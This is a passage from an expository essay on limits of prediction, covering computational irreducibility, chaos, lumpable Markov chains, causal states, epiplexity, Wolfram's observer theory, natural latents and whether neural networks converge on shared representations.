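Irreducibility is hard to define exactly. As *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out, it is not enough to require that a program go through all the earlier steps to reach step n, because it might go through slightly altered versions of them and save no real work. To allow for this, Zwirn and Delahaye call a process irreducible if every program that can compute all its steps has to produce, in order, data from which each earlier step can be computed with little extra work. They prove that no such program can be substantially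 faster than an efficient step-by-step simulation. The definition is about programs that work for every step, because for any single step a trivial program can just print the answer.

Some limits on shortcuts are proven. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems take a long time to solve no matter which program one uses. For an input of length n, for example, some problems can be solved in about n²(log n)² steps but not in about n². Zwirn and Delahaye use this to show that no one can speed up a universal computer by more than a factor of about (log n)². A larger speed-up would apply to every program the computer runs, including programs for problems that the theorem proves can't be solved that fast. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) applies the theorem to language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It proves that, under mild conditions,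 such models can solve strictly more problems when the number of allowed steps rises from r to even a slightly higher power of r.

These theorems show that no large shortcut works for all computations, but they do not rule out a shortcut for a particular process, such as Rule 30 from a single black cell. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed that process as an unproven candidate for having no shortcut, along with Rule 110, which can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) remarks that Wolfram seems to take no position on whether the shortcuts do not exist or are just unknown. It also mentions a complication, a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum which implies that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one.

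The history of prime numbers is a reason to be careful with such conjectures. Zwirn and Delahaye's list of candidates includes the function that gives the nth prime, but the nth prime can be located in far fewer steps than it would take to list the primes before it. This is done with modern versions of a method that Ernst Meissel discovered in the nineteenth century for counting the primes below a limit without finding each of them. Meissel used his method to show that there are 5,761,455 primes below 100 million.

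Some questions about the future have no general method of solution, however much time is allowed for the calculation. *Undecidability of Hitting Times in Computably Described Quantum Dynamics* (2025) describes a single fixed law for which no program can determine, for every pair of a starting state and a target state, whether the system ever reaches the target. The law can imitate a universal computer, so such a program would also determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result applies only when the question has no time limit. A program can still compute what the system does in the next thousand steps, and for simpler systems there can be a general method for determining whether they ever reach a target.

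### Predicting in time to act

Irreducibility limits how few steps a prediction can take, but a faster computer can still finish those steps before the process does. Suppose a process takes one step per second and has no shortcut. A computer that simulates a billion of its steps per second can predict about 32 years ahead in one second. Clairaut and two collaborators took months to calculate the return of Halley's comet, which takes about 76 years to go around the sun. They did not need to skip steps, because they could calculate faster than the comet moved.

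This works best for parts of the world that are simple or isolated. An eclipse depends mainly on the positions and motions of the sun, the earth and the moon, and hardly at all on what people do. If outside influences are weak, an agent can leave most of the world, including itself, out of the calculation, so neither the diagonal question nor the time delay is an obstacle.

Even when the calculation is easy, the agent may not know the starting state well enough to predict the outcome. The logistic map is a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). If the starting number is sin²θ, the result after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so the agent can skip the steps in between. But any error in θ doubles at every step, and an error of one part in 10¹⁵ makes the prediction worthless after about 50 steps. This rapid growth of tiny differences in the starting state is called chaos. A better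 measurement would extend the prediction, but a faster computer would not. With an irreducible process, an agent that knows the starting state perfectly may still have a great deal of computing to do.

An agent usually needs to know much less than the state of the whole world before it acts. A driver at a railway crossing needs to know whether the train will arrive before the car is across, and a rough estimate now is more useful than an exact one in an hour. The driver can decide by working out what would happen if the car waits and what would happen if it goes, without first predicting which they will choose.

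Step 2 of the argument, that a part of the world cannot simulate the whole world, therefore needs qualification. A computer with enough memory can do it, but it will finish after the events it simulates. An agent much smaller than its world can generally predict only parts of it. The agent may still have the right law, just as an astronomer who runs out of time halfway through a calculation has no prediction but may have exactly the right equations.

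## How can a model that discards detail still predict correctly?

An agent much smaller than its world has to predict from descriptions that leave out most of the detail. Leaving out detail does not make a prediction worse if the future of the macrostate depends only on the current macrostate, and not on which of its microstates the system is in.

Suppose each cell in a row of a million is black or white, and all of them change color at every tick. Someone who knows only that 300,000 cells are black can predict that 700,000 will be black after the next tick. They can't say which ones, but a complete list of the cells would not improve their prediction of the number.

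Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, write the condition as an equation:

π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x))

Here x is a microstate, φ is the law that turns it into the next microstate, π replaces a microstate with its macrostate, and ψ is a law for macrostates. The equation means that running the detailed system and then summarizing the result gives the same macrostate as summarizing first and then applying ψ. In the toy world, π counts the black cells and ψ turns a count of k into 1,000,000 − k.

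### A frog on four lily pads

Many laws give only probabilities. A Markov chain is a system in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose a frog lives on four lily pads, two in the sun and two in the shade, and moves or stays put once a minute with these probabilities, in percent:

| Now on | To pad 1 (sun) | To pad 2 (sun) | To pad 3 (shade) | To pad 4 (shade) | Sun in total |
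|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad 1 (sun) | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Pad 2 (sun) | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Pad 3 (shade) | 15 | 35 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Pad 4 (shade) | 15 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

An observer groups the pads into two pairs and records only "sun" or "shade". The two sunny pads have different rows in the table, but from either one the frog has an 80 percent chance of being in the sun a minute later. From either shady pad the chance is 50 percent. The observer can therefore replace the table with one that has only two states. In the new table, the chance that a frog now in the sun will be in the sun two minutes later is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The full table gives exactly the same answer, whichever sunny pad the frog started on.

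A chain that can be grouped in this way is lumpable. Atay and colleagues restate the test for it, a theorem from a textbook by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. If B₁, B₂ and so on are the groups, the grouped system is a Markov chain exactly when, for every pair of groups Bᵢ and Bⱼ,

Σ P(x, y) = pᵢⱼ for every x in Bᵢ, summing over all y in Bⱼ.

P(x, y) is the probability of going from state x to state y, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from group i to group j. *State aggregations in Markov chains and block models of networks* (2020) notes that the small table then simulates the full chain's movement between groups exactly. So shminux's description of models as compressions that predict "with some loss of accuracy" is not true of all lossy models. The frog's observer cannot recover the pad number, but can predict sun and shade as accurately as someone who knows it.

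Now suppose only the second row changes. From pad 2, the frog goes to pads 1 and 2 with probability 10 percent each, and to pads 3 and 4 with probability 40 percent each. The chance of sun a minute later is still 80 percent from pad 1 but only 20 percent from pad 2, so no single forecast is right for both. In the long run the frog now spends a quarter of its time on each pad, so the best single forecast from "sun" is the average, 50 percent. That is 30 percentage points too low for pad 1 and 30 too high for pad 2.

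Discarding detail also makes the past useful for prediction. If the frog was in the sun a minute ago and is in the sun now, it has a 70 percent chance of being on pad 1, and its chance of sun in the next minute is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent. If it has just come from the shade, it is probably on pad 2, and the chance of sun is 38 percent. The frog has no memory, since its next move depends only on its present pad. But earlier entries in the record of sun and shade still help predict the next one, because they contain clues about the detail that the observer discarded.

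The observer can repair the model by keeping one more distinction. With three groups (pad 1, pad 2 and shade), the chain is lumpable again, because each shady pad leads to pad 1 with 15 percent probability and to pad 2 with 35 percent probability. Similarly, physicists track a moving particle's velocity as well as its position because they need both to determine where it will be next.

*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes that exact lumpability is rare and that some chains have no useful grouping at all. Two groupings always work, but neither is useful. One puts every state in its own group, which doesn't make the model any smaller. The other puts all the states in one group, which predicts only that the system will stay in that group.

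### Why the detail drops out of planets and gases

Engineers build some systems so that the detail won't matter. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer that carries out the instruction c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues look for natural systems with levels that are self-contained in the same way.

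Astronomers, for example, often treat a planet as a point mass when they calculate its orbit, which leaves out its mountains, oceans and core. Isaac Newton proved that a ball whose density depends only on the distance from its center attracts outside objects exactly as if all its mass were at the center. The near side pulls harder than it would if its mass were at the center, the far side pulls less, and these differences cancel completely.

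The earth is slightly flattened, so the cancellation isn't perfect. But the error from its shape, as a fraction of the force, shrinks with the square of the distance. At the distance of the sun, it is a few parts in a trillion. For a satellite a few hundred kilometers up, it is about one part in a thousand, which is enough to turn the plane of the International Space Station's orbit by about five degrees a day. The point-mass model therefore predicts the earth's path around the sun very accurately, but it is inadequate for predicting the station's path around the earth.

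In a gas, the detail averages out instead. The pressure on a container's wall is the combined effect of an enormous number of molecular impacts. When N independent contributions add up, the typical relative deviation from the average shrinks as 1/√N. The share of heads is typically off by about 16 percentage points in ten coin tosses and by half a point in 10,000. A liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so deviations of this kind are several parts in a trillion.

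Averaging explains why the pressure is steady. For pressure and temperature to be enough to predict what the gas will do next, the remaining detail must also stop affecting the outcome. Molecular collisions conserve the total energy but quickly scramble almost everything else about the arrangement, so the future pressure soon depends on little except the energy, the volume and the number of molecules. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium as an obvious case in which the present values predict as well as their whole history.

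Even here the condition holds only for nearly all microstates. Suppose a gas has escaped from a bottle and spread through a sealed room. If someone reversed the velocity of every molecule, the pressure and temperature would not change at that moment, but the gas would then flow back into the bottle. We can still reliably predict that the gas will stay spread out, because the microstates that would return it to the bottle are an extremely small share of those compatible with the macrostate.

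### Measuring the trade between size and accuracy

When leaving out detail does make predictions worse, information theory can measure the loss. The basic quantity is the mutual information I(A; B), the average number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero if A and B are independent, and one bit if A is a fair coin toss and B is a reliable report of the result.

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the smallest description that keeps the average error within a chosen limit:

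R(D) = min I(X; X̃), over all codes for which the average of d(x, x̃) is at most D.

X is the original, such as a photograph or a series of measurements, and X̃ is its compressed version. A code p(x̃|x) gives the probability of storing x̃ when the original is x. The distortion d(x, x̃) measures how bad it is to have x̃ in place of x. D is the average distortion the user will accept, and R(D) is the number of bits needed per item.

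Even a record of fair coin tosses can be made much shorter if some of the tosses may be wrong. An obvious method is to store half of the tosses and guess the others, which gets a quarter of them wrong. The theory shows how much better a code can do. Let D be the share of wrong tosses, between zero and one half. For a fair coin,

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

At D = 0.11 this is half a bit per toss. So the best codes, which encode long blocks of tosses together, also halve the length of the record, but with errors in only about 11 percent of the tosses.

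The formula works for any distortion function but does not determine which one to use. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argue that an arbitrary choice of distortion function is an arbitrary choice of which features matter. In their example, a transcript of recorded speech takes up far less space than the sound wave and preserves all the words, but does not help someone identify the speaker by voice.

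They propose naming a second variable, Y, that the summary should be informative about, such as the words or the speaker's identity. The best summary minimizes

I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y).

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the original, and the second is the number it keeps about Y, multiplied by a weight β. At β = 0, only brevity counts, so the best summary is blank. As β grows, the best summary keeps more detail. Tishby and colleagues call the method the information bottleneck because everything the original can reveal about Y has to pass through the small summary.

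For prediction, X is the past and Y is the future. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, look for the model that maximizes

I(R; future) − λ I(past; R),

where R is the state of the model and λ is the price of each bit it keeps about the past. This is the same trade as before, with λ in the role of 1/β.

How much predictive power a model loses through compression depends on the process. Still and colleagues start with the endlessly repeating sequence 00110011. Two bits of information about its future are available, and they specify which of the four positions in the cycle comes next. A model with four states stores two bits and predicts perfectly. The best model with two states stores one bit and captures one of the two bits about the future. One of its states assigns equal probability to 00 and 11 as the next two digits, and the other does the same for 01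 and 10, so the model represents part of a fully deterministic sequence as random.

In another example, Still and colleagues use a sequence in which two random digits are followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same, and the pattern repeats. Their models use the last three digits to predict the next two. The full model has eight states. The best model with four states is a third of the size and captures half of the information about the future. To capture 90 percent, a model must be 70 percent of the full size.

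In the Golden Mean process, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by either digit with equal probability. The last three digits contain about 2.25 bits of information, but only the last digit, which contains about 0.92 bits, matters for predicting the next one. A model can discard the other 59 percent of the information and predict just as well.

### Grouping pasts that have the same future

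The Golden Mean model puts all pasts that end in 0 into one group and all pasts that end in 1 into another. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, developed the general theory of such groups, which they call causal states. Two pasts are in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

ε(s) = { s′ : P(future | s′) = P(future | s) }

Here s and s′ are complete past histories, P(future | s) is the probability distribution over futures after the history s, and ε(s) is the causal state that s belongs to. The average number of bits needed to specify the current causal state is the statistical complexity,

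C = −Σ P(σ) log₂ P(σ),

where the sum is over all causal states σ and P(σ) is the probability of being in each.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no summary of the past predicts better than the causal states, and that no equally good grouping is simpler. A summary can't be more informative about the future than the past itself, and the causal states are exactly as informative as the past because each contains only pasts with identical forecasts. Any other grouping that predicts equally well can't mix pasts from two causal states (apart from cases with zero probability), because that would blend two different forecasts into one and increase the uncertainty. It can only divide the causal states more finely, which takes at least as much memory. Still and colleagues show that their method finds the causal states as λ approaches zero.

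Which details a model keeps can matter more than how many. Another process that Still and colleagues analyze, the Even Process, produces random digits in which every unbroken run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. If the last hundred digits were all 1s, someone who remembers only those digits can't tell whether the run can end there or needs another 1. A single bit, recording whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, would be enough to tell.

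These results assume that the observer knows the probabilities of the process and has an unlimited record of its past. Real observers have to estimate the probabilities from a limited record. With a sample of 100 digits, Still and colleagues recovered the correct two states of the Golden Mean process. For the Even Process, they found three states where two are enough in the long run, because their method looked back only three digits. Some processes have infinitely many causal states (*Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, 2014), so any finite model of them must lose some predictive power.

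Shalizi and Moore apply causal states to a cubic centimeter of argon gas at a fixed temperature and pressure. Specifying its internal energy, which fluctuates slightly, takes 33.3 bits, while specifying its microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Of the 33.3 bits, 28.9 (87 percent) are informative about the energy a millisecond later. Only half of the microstate's bits are informative about the microstate a nanosecond later, even though predicting over an interval a million times shorter is much easier. Over a millisecond, the share would be close to zero. The energy is a tiny part of the information in the gas, but it can be predicted from its current value far better than the microstate can.

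### Chaos and the limits of precision

In a chaotic system such as the logistic map, the effects of small discarded details grow. A simpler example is the rule "double the number and drop the whole part", applied to a number between 0 and 1. Under this rule, 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part removes the digit that has moved past the point.

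Someone who knows the starting number to one part in a million knows about its first 20 binary digits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each step removes one of them, so after 20 steps the current number depends only on digits that nobody measured. An initial error of e grows to e × 2ⁿ after n steps, so a prediction lasts for about log₂(1/e) steps. Measuring a million times more precisely, to one part in a trillion, adds only about 20 steps. A prediction a thousand steps ahead would require an initial error of less than one part in 10³⁰¹.

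The long-run statistics are still easy to predict. For almost every starting number, the sequence spends half its time below one half. Over a million steps, the count will usually be within about a thousand of 500,000. The logistic map produces numbers below one quarter a third of the time. Both predictions assume only that the starting number is not one of the rare exceptions. (Under the doubling rule, one exception is 1/7, which leads to 2/7, then 4/7, then 1/7 again, and so spends two thirds of its time below one half.) Similarly, a meteorologist in Chicago can predict that July will be warmer than January without being able to say whether it will rain on a particular day six months from now.

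Such statistics are predictable only while the conditions that produce them stay the same. If the sun's output changed, the averages for Chicago would change too. Some systems also have several long-run patterns of behavior, and which one they settle into depends on where they start.

The doubling rule is deterministic, but if the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an observer who records only "lower half" or "upper half" sees a sequence that looks just like fair coin tosses. This coarse description is an exact Markov chain, with a 50 percent chance of each half at every step. Atay and colleagues mention this effect, in which grouping produces randomness that the detailed law does not contain. They also mention the reverse, in which random events at the detailed level average out and leave a nearly deterministic law for the whole, as in a gas.

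### Correct forecasts at different levels of detail

A coarse or probabilistic prediction can be entirely correct without correctly predicting the details. In the version of the frog's world with the changed second row, suppose that whenever the frog is in the sun, three people forecast whether it will be in the sun a minute later. One always gives a 50 percent chance. Another remembers where the frog was a minute earlier and says 62 or 38 percent. The third can see which pad the frog is on and says 80 or 20 percent.

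All three are right, in the sense that sun follows each forecast as often as the forecaster said it would. But they leave different amounts of uncertainty, on average 1 bit for the first person, 0.96 bits for the one with a memory and 0.72 bits for the one who can see the pads. So a probabilistic forecast can be right even when there is more to know. It can also be right when the law involves no chance, as a forecast of 50 percent is for the doubling rule.

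Someone who forecasts the doubling rule may know the law perfectly, but they lack the later digits of the starting number, which are part of the state. Without those digits they can't work out the detailed consequences, so their errors about individual steps are not evidence that they have the law wrong.

### Is it the world or the question?

In the original frog table, a coarse model of sun and shade is exact. Suppose the observer instead wants to know whether the pad number is odd or even. Pads 1 and 3 are both odd, but the chance that the next number is odd is 70 percent from pad 1 and 35 percent from pad 3, so this coarse model fails. The observer's question determines the grouping, but whether it works depends on the frog's probabilities, which are the same in both cases. Atay and colleagues make the same point about Markov chains in general. Different properties of a system correspond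 to different groupings, and some of these may give a self-contained description while others don't.

Shalizi and Moore reach a similar conclusion about the macrostates of physics. In their account, people choose what to observe and predict, and the microscopic dynamics then fix which distinctions are needed to predict it. If macrostates merely reflected what people don't know, they remark, an ice cube would melt because someone had become sufficiently ignorant of it. But if there were one objectively correct set of macrostates, physicists would have to use a single level of description, and they successfully use several. For example, one theory predicts the average properties of a whole body of fluid, while another predicts how density varies from place to place within it.

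Coarse models succeed partly because people have given up on questions that have no good coarse answer. Shalizi and Moore note that physicists have selected the variables of thermodynamics for their relevance over a long time. Physicists stopped using variables that predicted nothing.

Selection can't be the whole explanation, because there had to be some good variables to select. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) argues that the universe is intelligible only because it allows coarse-graining. If every interaction depended sensitively on the exact position of every atom, nothing smaller than the universe could predict anything. This is plausible for a world with as much irregular detail as ours, but slightly too strong in general, since a small agent could also predict a world whose complete state was very regular, such as a row of strictly alternating cells.

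Li also argues that a limited agent has to group its observations in order to learn at all, because exact observations almost never repeat. If an agent makes T observations and there are N equally likely possibilities, the chance that any two are the same is about

1 − exp(−T²/(2N)).

A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ different images. If all of them were equally likely, a camera that took a billion pictures, or about 30 per second for a year, would have less than one chance in a trillion of taking the same picture twice. An agent that treated every image as unique could never learn what usually follows what. It has to group some images together, and it learns something useful only if the images in a group tend to have similar consequences.

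Some groupings work for a wide range of systems. Shalizi and Moore say it is an unsolved puzzle why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, including systems with very different microscopic physics. The renormalization group, a mathematical method for following how a theory changes with scale, explains some similar cases.

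## Would different limited minds keep the same features of the world?

In the frog's world, the observer's question determined which grouping of lily pads to try, and the frog's behavior determined whether that grouping worked. Minds also differ in their senses, memory and computing power. If these differences lead them to different models of the same world, a model's content may seem to depend more on the mind that has it than on the world.

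The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of minds will converge on the same useful summaries of their environment. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay criticizing the hypothesis, argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike.

### Senses, memory and goals

Suppose two systems explore the same place, one with a color camera and the other with a black-and-white camera. Only the system with the color camera is likely to form a concept of blue.

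The essay illustrates the effects of memory and goals with a simple game. An agent moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid of pixels and can turn each pixel black or white. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. An agent with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. An agent that has to keep its program short will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If another agent with equally little memory scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the central square, it needs the categories "rim" and "center" instead.

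A defender of the hypothesis replied that sufficiently capable agents need to share an environment to converge on the same abstractions, but not senses or goals. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but have built instruments that detect both. An agent with general abilities can pick up almost any useful abstraction when it needs to, while a narrower agent uses only some of them. The defender accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose agents with different goals did not converge.

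The pixel game makes goals look more important than they often are. Its pixels do not affect one another, so nothing in the grid favors one grouping over another. In a gas, the dynamics rule out most alternatives. Even an agent that only wants to know where one molecule will be in an hour has to rely on the same few variables as everyone else, such as the gas's volume and temperature, because collisions soon make a rough measurement of the molecule useless.

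### Structure for one observer, noise for another

Computing power can make a bigger difference, because data that is orderly to one observer can look like pure noise to another. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this by dividing the information in data into two parts. Epiplexity (for "epistemic complexity") is the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract, and time-bounded entropy is the remainder, which looks random to that observer.

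The definition starts with all the programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset, and generate samples, within a time limit T. The best program for data X is the one that minimizes the total length of a two-part description:

P* = the program P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data for someone who already has the program. The two parts of the shortest description are the two quantities:

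epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|
time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best program for a long record of its flips is very short, because it only has to state the odds. Nearly all of the description goes to the outcomes, so the record has almost no epiplexity and a great deal of entropy. A string of a million alternating bits has very little of either.

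The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Someone who has the seed can compute every bit, and the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about the combined length of the seed and the generator. But the generator is secure only if nobody without the seed can tell its output from coin tosses in a feasible amount of time.

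Finzi and colleagues prove what this implies for an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If a generator produces n bits, and such an observer can distinguish them from random bits with an advantage of at most ε, then

H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. When ε is negligible, nearly all of the string is random to the observer, and it contains almost no structure that the observer could learn. The theorem applies only if secure generators exist, which in turn requires one-way functions. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved that they exist.

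### Objects that the rule never mentions

A lack of computing power can also lead an observer to learn more about a system than its rule contains. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. The rule refers only to cells and their neighbors, but objects appear on the grid, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell away diagonally every four steps.

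An observer with enough computing time can predict the Game of Life's grid by applying the rule repeatedly, without the concept of a glider. An observer with less time can do fairly well by recognizing the objects and learning their speeds and what happens when they collide. This takes a longer program but less computation. Finzi and colleagues define a kind of emergence in which both observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference grows without limit as the system gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

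Finzi and colleagues' experimental evidence comes from Rule 54, one of Wolfram's rules for rows of cells. They trained neural networks to predict a row many steps ahead. When networks predicted the final row directly, their epiplexity rose with their computing budget, presumably because they learned more about the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. If so, given the same data, observers with less computing power kept a catalogue of patterns, while those with more kept the rule.

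The data also affects what a model learns. In another experiment, language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. Under Rule 15, they quickly learned to predict it as well as possible, and there was little to learn. Under Rule 30, they made no progress, so nearly everything counted as random. Under Rule 54, they kept improving slowly and extracted much more structure than under the other two rules.

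A predictor can need skills that played no part in producing the data. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. In one experiment, a program generated a sequence from a random Markov chain with eight states, using the full table of probabilities, so it had nothing to estimate. Models received only part of the table, followed by the sequence, and learned to use the entries they had and estimate the missing ones from the sequence.

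Even the order of the data affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others on games with the final position listed first. A model can work out the final position by following the moves, but inferring the moves from the position is harder. Models trained on the harder format extracted more structure. After further training, they were about as good as the others at chess puzzles but much better at judging which side was ahead.

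Epiplexity was only a tiny part of the total information in text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, and more than 99 percent of the information in the images appeared random to the models. These figures are estimates, because nobody can search through every possible program. The simpler of the two estimation methods usually gives values several times higher than the more rigorous one, but they mostly agree on which datasets have more structure, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the amounts.

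### Wolfram's observer theory

An observer's limits can determine whether it notices gliders. Wolfram (2023) goes further in *Observer Theory*, arguing that our limits as observers also determine which laws of physics we find.

For Wolfram, observing means treating many different states as equivalent. A piston, for example, responds in the same way to many different arrangements of gas molecules. He supposes that the "ruliad", the combined result of all possible computations, underlies everything. Observers are parts of it and sample it in their own way. In his account, people's computational limits and their belief that they persist through time are enough to yield the main laws of twentieth-century physics.

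Wolfram's most familiar case is the Second Law of thermodynamics, the tendency of disorder to increase. Molecular motion is computationally irreducible, so bounded observers cannot trace it and instead describe it as random. He gives a similar explanation for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He supposes that space is a network of discrete elements that changes step by step. Observers who cannot follow the details perceive a continuous space that obeys Einstein's equations. For quantum mechanics, he supposes that the network can change in many ways at once, so histories branch and merge. Observers who believe they have a single thread of experience combine many branches into one.

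The essay describes these results as derivations but does not give the derivations. The most developed derivation is for general relativity. In 2020 Jonathan Gorard, who worked with Wolfram, argued that networks of this kind obey Einstein's equations on large scales if their rules meet certain conditions. One condition is that the order of updates does not affect which events cause which. These are conditions on the network, so the result does not follow from the nature of observers alone. Wolfram leaves open how to obtain the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, and whether some feature of observers explains why space has three dimensions. He only suspects that some of the Standard Model's parameters reflect what observers are like.

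Soon after Wolfram announced the project in 2020, the physicist Daniel Harlow of MIT told *Scientific American* that experiments have confirmed quantum physics and general relativity to many decimal places, whereas Wolfram's successes were qualitative at best. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the framework was so flexible that its supporters could attach almost any physics to it. That flexibility would seriously undermine the claim that observers like us must find the laws we do, because a framework that could accommodate other laws just as easily would not explain why we find these.

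The argument about the Second Law also attributes too much to the observer. As with Shalizi and Moore's ice cube, ignorance of the molecules does not affect them. The observer's limits may explain why people describe a gas by its temperature and entropy, but explaining why the gas spreads out from an open bottle also requires the fact that it started out concentrated there.

### What two good models must have in common

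A theorem supports the case that different limited minds would converge on the same features. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different concepts to do so. Each agent's model has a latent variable, a quantity the agent does not observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

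Suppose a machine makes dice in matching pairs, red or blue with equal probability, and someone rolls a pair. Let X₁ be the color and number of the left die, and X₂ the color and number of the right die. Alice uses the color of the pair as her latent variable Λ. It meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows the color, the left die reveals nothing more about the right one.
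- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either die alone is enough to determine the color.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, each using a latent variable that satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

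In the dice example, suppose Bob's latent variable sometimes left the color uncertain. Since both dice have the same color, seeing the left die would then help him predict the right die. That would violate mediation, so his latent variable must determine the color.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob can choose different latent variables. He could use everything about the left die, since he would then have nothing left to learn about that die. He could also use everything about the right die. Alice therefore needs a latent variable that she could work out from either die alone. If she used the color together with the left die's number, Bob could not recover it from the right die.

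The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand flips. Both batches will usually have the same majority, heads or tails. After seeing one batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

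Temperature is an approximate natural latent of a gas in equilibrium. An observer can estimate it from any sizable portion of the gas, and portions that are far enough apart are nearly independent once it is known. This helps explain why observers with different concepts would all need temperature, or something from which they could calculate it. Limited memory makes observers more likely to converge on the same variable, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. For example, someone who can remember only one bit about the left die and wants to predict the right one should remember the color.

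The guarantee does not cover every pair of minds. A color-blind Bob makes no predictions about color, so the theorem does not imply that his model must include it. The theorem also applies only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts X₁ and X₂. And many systems have no natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, for example, but no quantity can both be learned from either height alone and account for the whole correlation.

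Two agents can make close predictions and still keep different features of the world. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which a channel carries a million-bit message. The first agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the second is almost certain that the output and input are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2^−50, so their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. But the message is an approximate natural latent for the first agent, while the second needs no latent variable.

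These agents disagree, however, because one expects a perfect copy and the other expects noise. The first hundred or so bits of input and output would almost certainly settle the question for both. The counterexample mainly shows that this measure can make very different expectations look similar. The same measure caused trouble in a related proof by Wentworth and Lorell, in which Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) gave a new proof with a different measure.

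### Do neural networks converge?

Convergence can be tested experimentally in neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in design and training data. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested whether different networks place the same items close together. For example, one can give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether photographs that are close together in the first model have captions that are close together in the second. They found that this agreement increased with the models' capability.

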